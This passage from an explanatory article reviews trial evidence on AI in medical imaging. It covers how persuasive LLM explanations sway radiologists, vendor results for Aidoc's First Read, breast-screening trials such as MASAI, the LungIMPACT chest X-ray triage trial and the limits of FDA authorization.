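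The researchers set up one strong assistant and one weak one. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of each image and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. AuntMinnie attributes the whole improvement to the written descriptions, but GPT-5 is also a newer model, so this comparison can't show how much the descriptions contributed.

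In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported this with a detailed description of the CT scan. The description scored four out of five for quality, but the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumor of the lung's lining. Four of five readers accepted the model's wrong answer. In another case, a diabetic man had a cough, and three of five readers initially chose the wrong diagnosis. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and explained why. All five readers then chose the correct diagnosis.

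Song and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easier to understand with a starting point. Suppose a reader accepts 40% of wrong suggestions, which means odds of 2 to 3. If we multiply those odds by the ratio for each factor, we get:

| What changes | Odds ratio | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 40% |
| A better-argued explanation | 1.71 | 53% |
| A more confident reader | 0.80 | 35% |
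| A more expert reader | 0.54 | 26% |

Expertise only partly protects readers from wrong suggestions. If the effects of expertise and better argument multiply, a more expert reader would accept a better-argued wrong suggestion 38% of the time, almost as often as the original reader.

Good explanations also make readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79). If readers start by rejecting 40% of these, a better explanation lowers that share by about 5.5 points. It also raises acceptance of wrong suggestions by about 13 points. With these invented starting rates, better explanations prevent more bad choices than they cause only if the model is right more than about 71% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy is just above that threshold, and GPT-4o's is far below it. The threshold would be lower if readers who rejected a wrong suggestion often chose another wrong diagnosis.

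Song and colleagues rated the explanations that the models happened to produce, so the persuasive ones may have come with cases that were confusing for other reasons. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* avoids this problem by randomly assigning radiologists to work without advice, or with GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five or a step-by-step argument. Random assignment makes any difference between the groups easier to attribute to the format.

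### Drafted reports in radiology

First Read, from the imaging company Aidoc, drafts a radiology report from the images for a radiologist to check and approve. In November 2026, Aidoc released its own preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent subspecialists reviewed the reports without knowing which radiologists had used the AI (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

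| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The company's headline figures are relative reductions in important discrepancies of 45% for CT and 31% for X-rays. In absolute terms, First Read was associated with one fewer important discrepancy per 50 CT reports and one fewer per 67 X-ray reports. That would still be valuable in a hospital that reads tens of thousands of scans a year.

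This evidence comes from the vendor of the product. Unless cases were randomly assigned to be read with First Read, the results could also reflect easier cases or more skilled radiologists. The reviewers' opinions also served as the reference standard, so a reviewer who misses the same small tumor as the draft will agree with the report, and only later tests would reveal the mistake.

### What breast-screening trials measured

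Breast screening has much better evidence, though it comes from AI tools that do far less than a foundation model. European programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 105,000 women received either this standard reading or AI-supported screening. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

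*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main results. The primary outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Counting them doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of the mammogram. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

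| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis found that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

ecancer reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but that difference could easily be chance. The ratio between the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and the result falls just inside it. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial therefore gives good evidence that screening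 can use far less of radiologists' time without becoming much worse, and weaker evidence that it becomes better.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years (interval cancers). Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises in either case. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group screened without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so more than two-thirds of the improvement would have occurred with no reduction in interval cancers.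 Results from later screening rounds should help to distinguish between these explanations.

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to decide who should get an extra test. The trial included 1,315 women whose mammograms looked clear but whom the AI rated as high-risk, and some of them received an MRI scan (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). Over 27 months, the researchers counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 millimeters and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. These occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three women with MRI and 17 without.

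The trial shows that MRI helps find cancer early in women this AI selects. It doesn't show directly that the AI selects women better than another method, because every woman in the trial had a high AI score. The researchers argue that the AI does select better, citing an earlier trial, DENSE, which selected women by breast density. MRI prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in DENSE and 19.4 per 1,000 in the AI trial, though the two trials studied different groups of women.

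The benefit also depends on where a program uses the AI. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes a comparison of 17 arrangements. The best balance of workload and detection came from using AI twice, once to replace one of the two human readers and once as an extra safety check.

Some proposals would remove radiologists from most readings. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 stored examinations from Norway. If radiologists had read only the scans that an AI rated as high-risk, they would have read about 70% fewer scans and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Stored scans can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every scan they received had been flagged as high-risk. England's EDITH trial of AI-assisted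 screening will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), and recruitment has begun (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

No trial of a foundation model is comparable to MASAI, which had about 160 times as many participants as the EyeFM trial and followed them for two years. The breadth of foundation models makes such a trial harder to design. A breast-screening tool looks for one disease, so researchers can count the cancers it missed. A model that reports on every organ in a CT scan can miss a tumor, a clot or a fracture, each with its own consequences and follow-up period.

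### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial in England tested an AI that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues randomly switched this feature on or off each day and analyzed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, gives the median reporting times.

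| Time from X-ray to | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The two-day difference in diagnosis could be due to chance, and patients' cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis. Even an instant report would have saved only about two of the 46 days. Most of the delay came after the report, while patients waited for a phone call, a CT appointment and a clinic visit. The NHS standard calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 of the 13,347 CT scans in the trial met it.

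Radiologists could see the AI's findings in both groups, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering the queue. It did not test whether the AI helps radiologists find more cancers, though some of the results suggest that it might. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist had reported nothing abnormal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays had been flagged by both the AI and the radiologist.

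Following up every disagreement would take a lot of work, however. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in fewer than a quarter of them.

### What would happen without the model?

A hospital deciding whether to use a model should compare it with the care its patients would otherwise get, which often doesn't include seeing a specialist right away. Trinoskey reports that ophthalmologists at Ohio State University, who took part in the EyeFM research, plan to put retinal cameras in primary care clinics. Many of the people they photograph might otherwise have no eye examination that year, so a model could miss some disease and still find more than the present system does. In Southampton, about 70% of the patients whom opticians referred for urgent care didn't need it, so a model could improve the queue without performing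 as well as an ophthalmologist.

Whether a model shortens waits depends on how long patients waited before, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model detects 80 of 100 patients with active wet AMD, and those 80 see a specialist after one week. The clinic puts the other 20 on its routine list, where they wait ten weeks. The average wait is then 2.8 weeks, which is a large improvement if everyone used to wait eight weeks but a longer wait if the clinic already saw everyone within two. In both cases the 20 missed patients wait longer than before, and if sight deteriorates faster as the weeks pass, the average understates the harm to them.

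A model as accurate as a specialist may add nothing where a specialist already reads every scan. Suppose a radiologist and a model each miss ten of 100 tumors. The model finds nothing new if they miss the same ten, but if they miss different ones, the two together could find all 100, provided the radiologist accepts the model's correct warnings. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. EyeFM's strengths differed usefully from those of the ophthalmologists. Ashraf and colleagues report that the model was better at finding disease, while the ophthalmologists were better at confirming that an eye was normal.

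Less experienced doctors have more room to improve with an AI model's help, but they may also get worse advice from it. In a study of brain MRI that AuntMinnie covered, four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents and four residents in neurology or neurosurgery each described 40 scans. GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses based on those descriptions, and its accuracy was closely tied to how good the descriptions were. A family doctor who can't describe what is wrong with a scan would therefore get little help from such a system, even if it worked well for a neuroradiologist. A model that reads the scan itself wouldn't need the doctor's description, provided it could interpret images well enough.

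### Authorization for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical software for a stated use, even when the underlying model could do much more. In January 2026, it cleared an Aidoc product that flags urgent findings on abdominal CT scans so radiologists can read those scans sooner. The product runs on the company's foundation model, CARE, but the clearance covers 11 new findings and three previously cleared ones (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

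First Read shares that product's underlying architecture, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, but drafting a report is a different use and needs its own authorization. Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA gave First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays in June 2026. This status is meant to speed up access to promising devices, but it is not a clearance. First Read was still investigational at the end of November.

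The same principle limits what a trial can support. EyeFM's results are evidence for giving the model to ophthalmologists who screen high-risk patients for common retinal diseases. An optician who wanted to use it alone to decide whether Mrs. Webb needs an urgent appointment would need evidence from a different trial.
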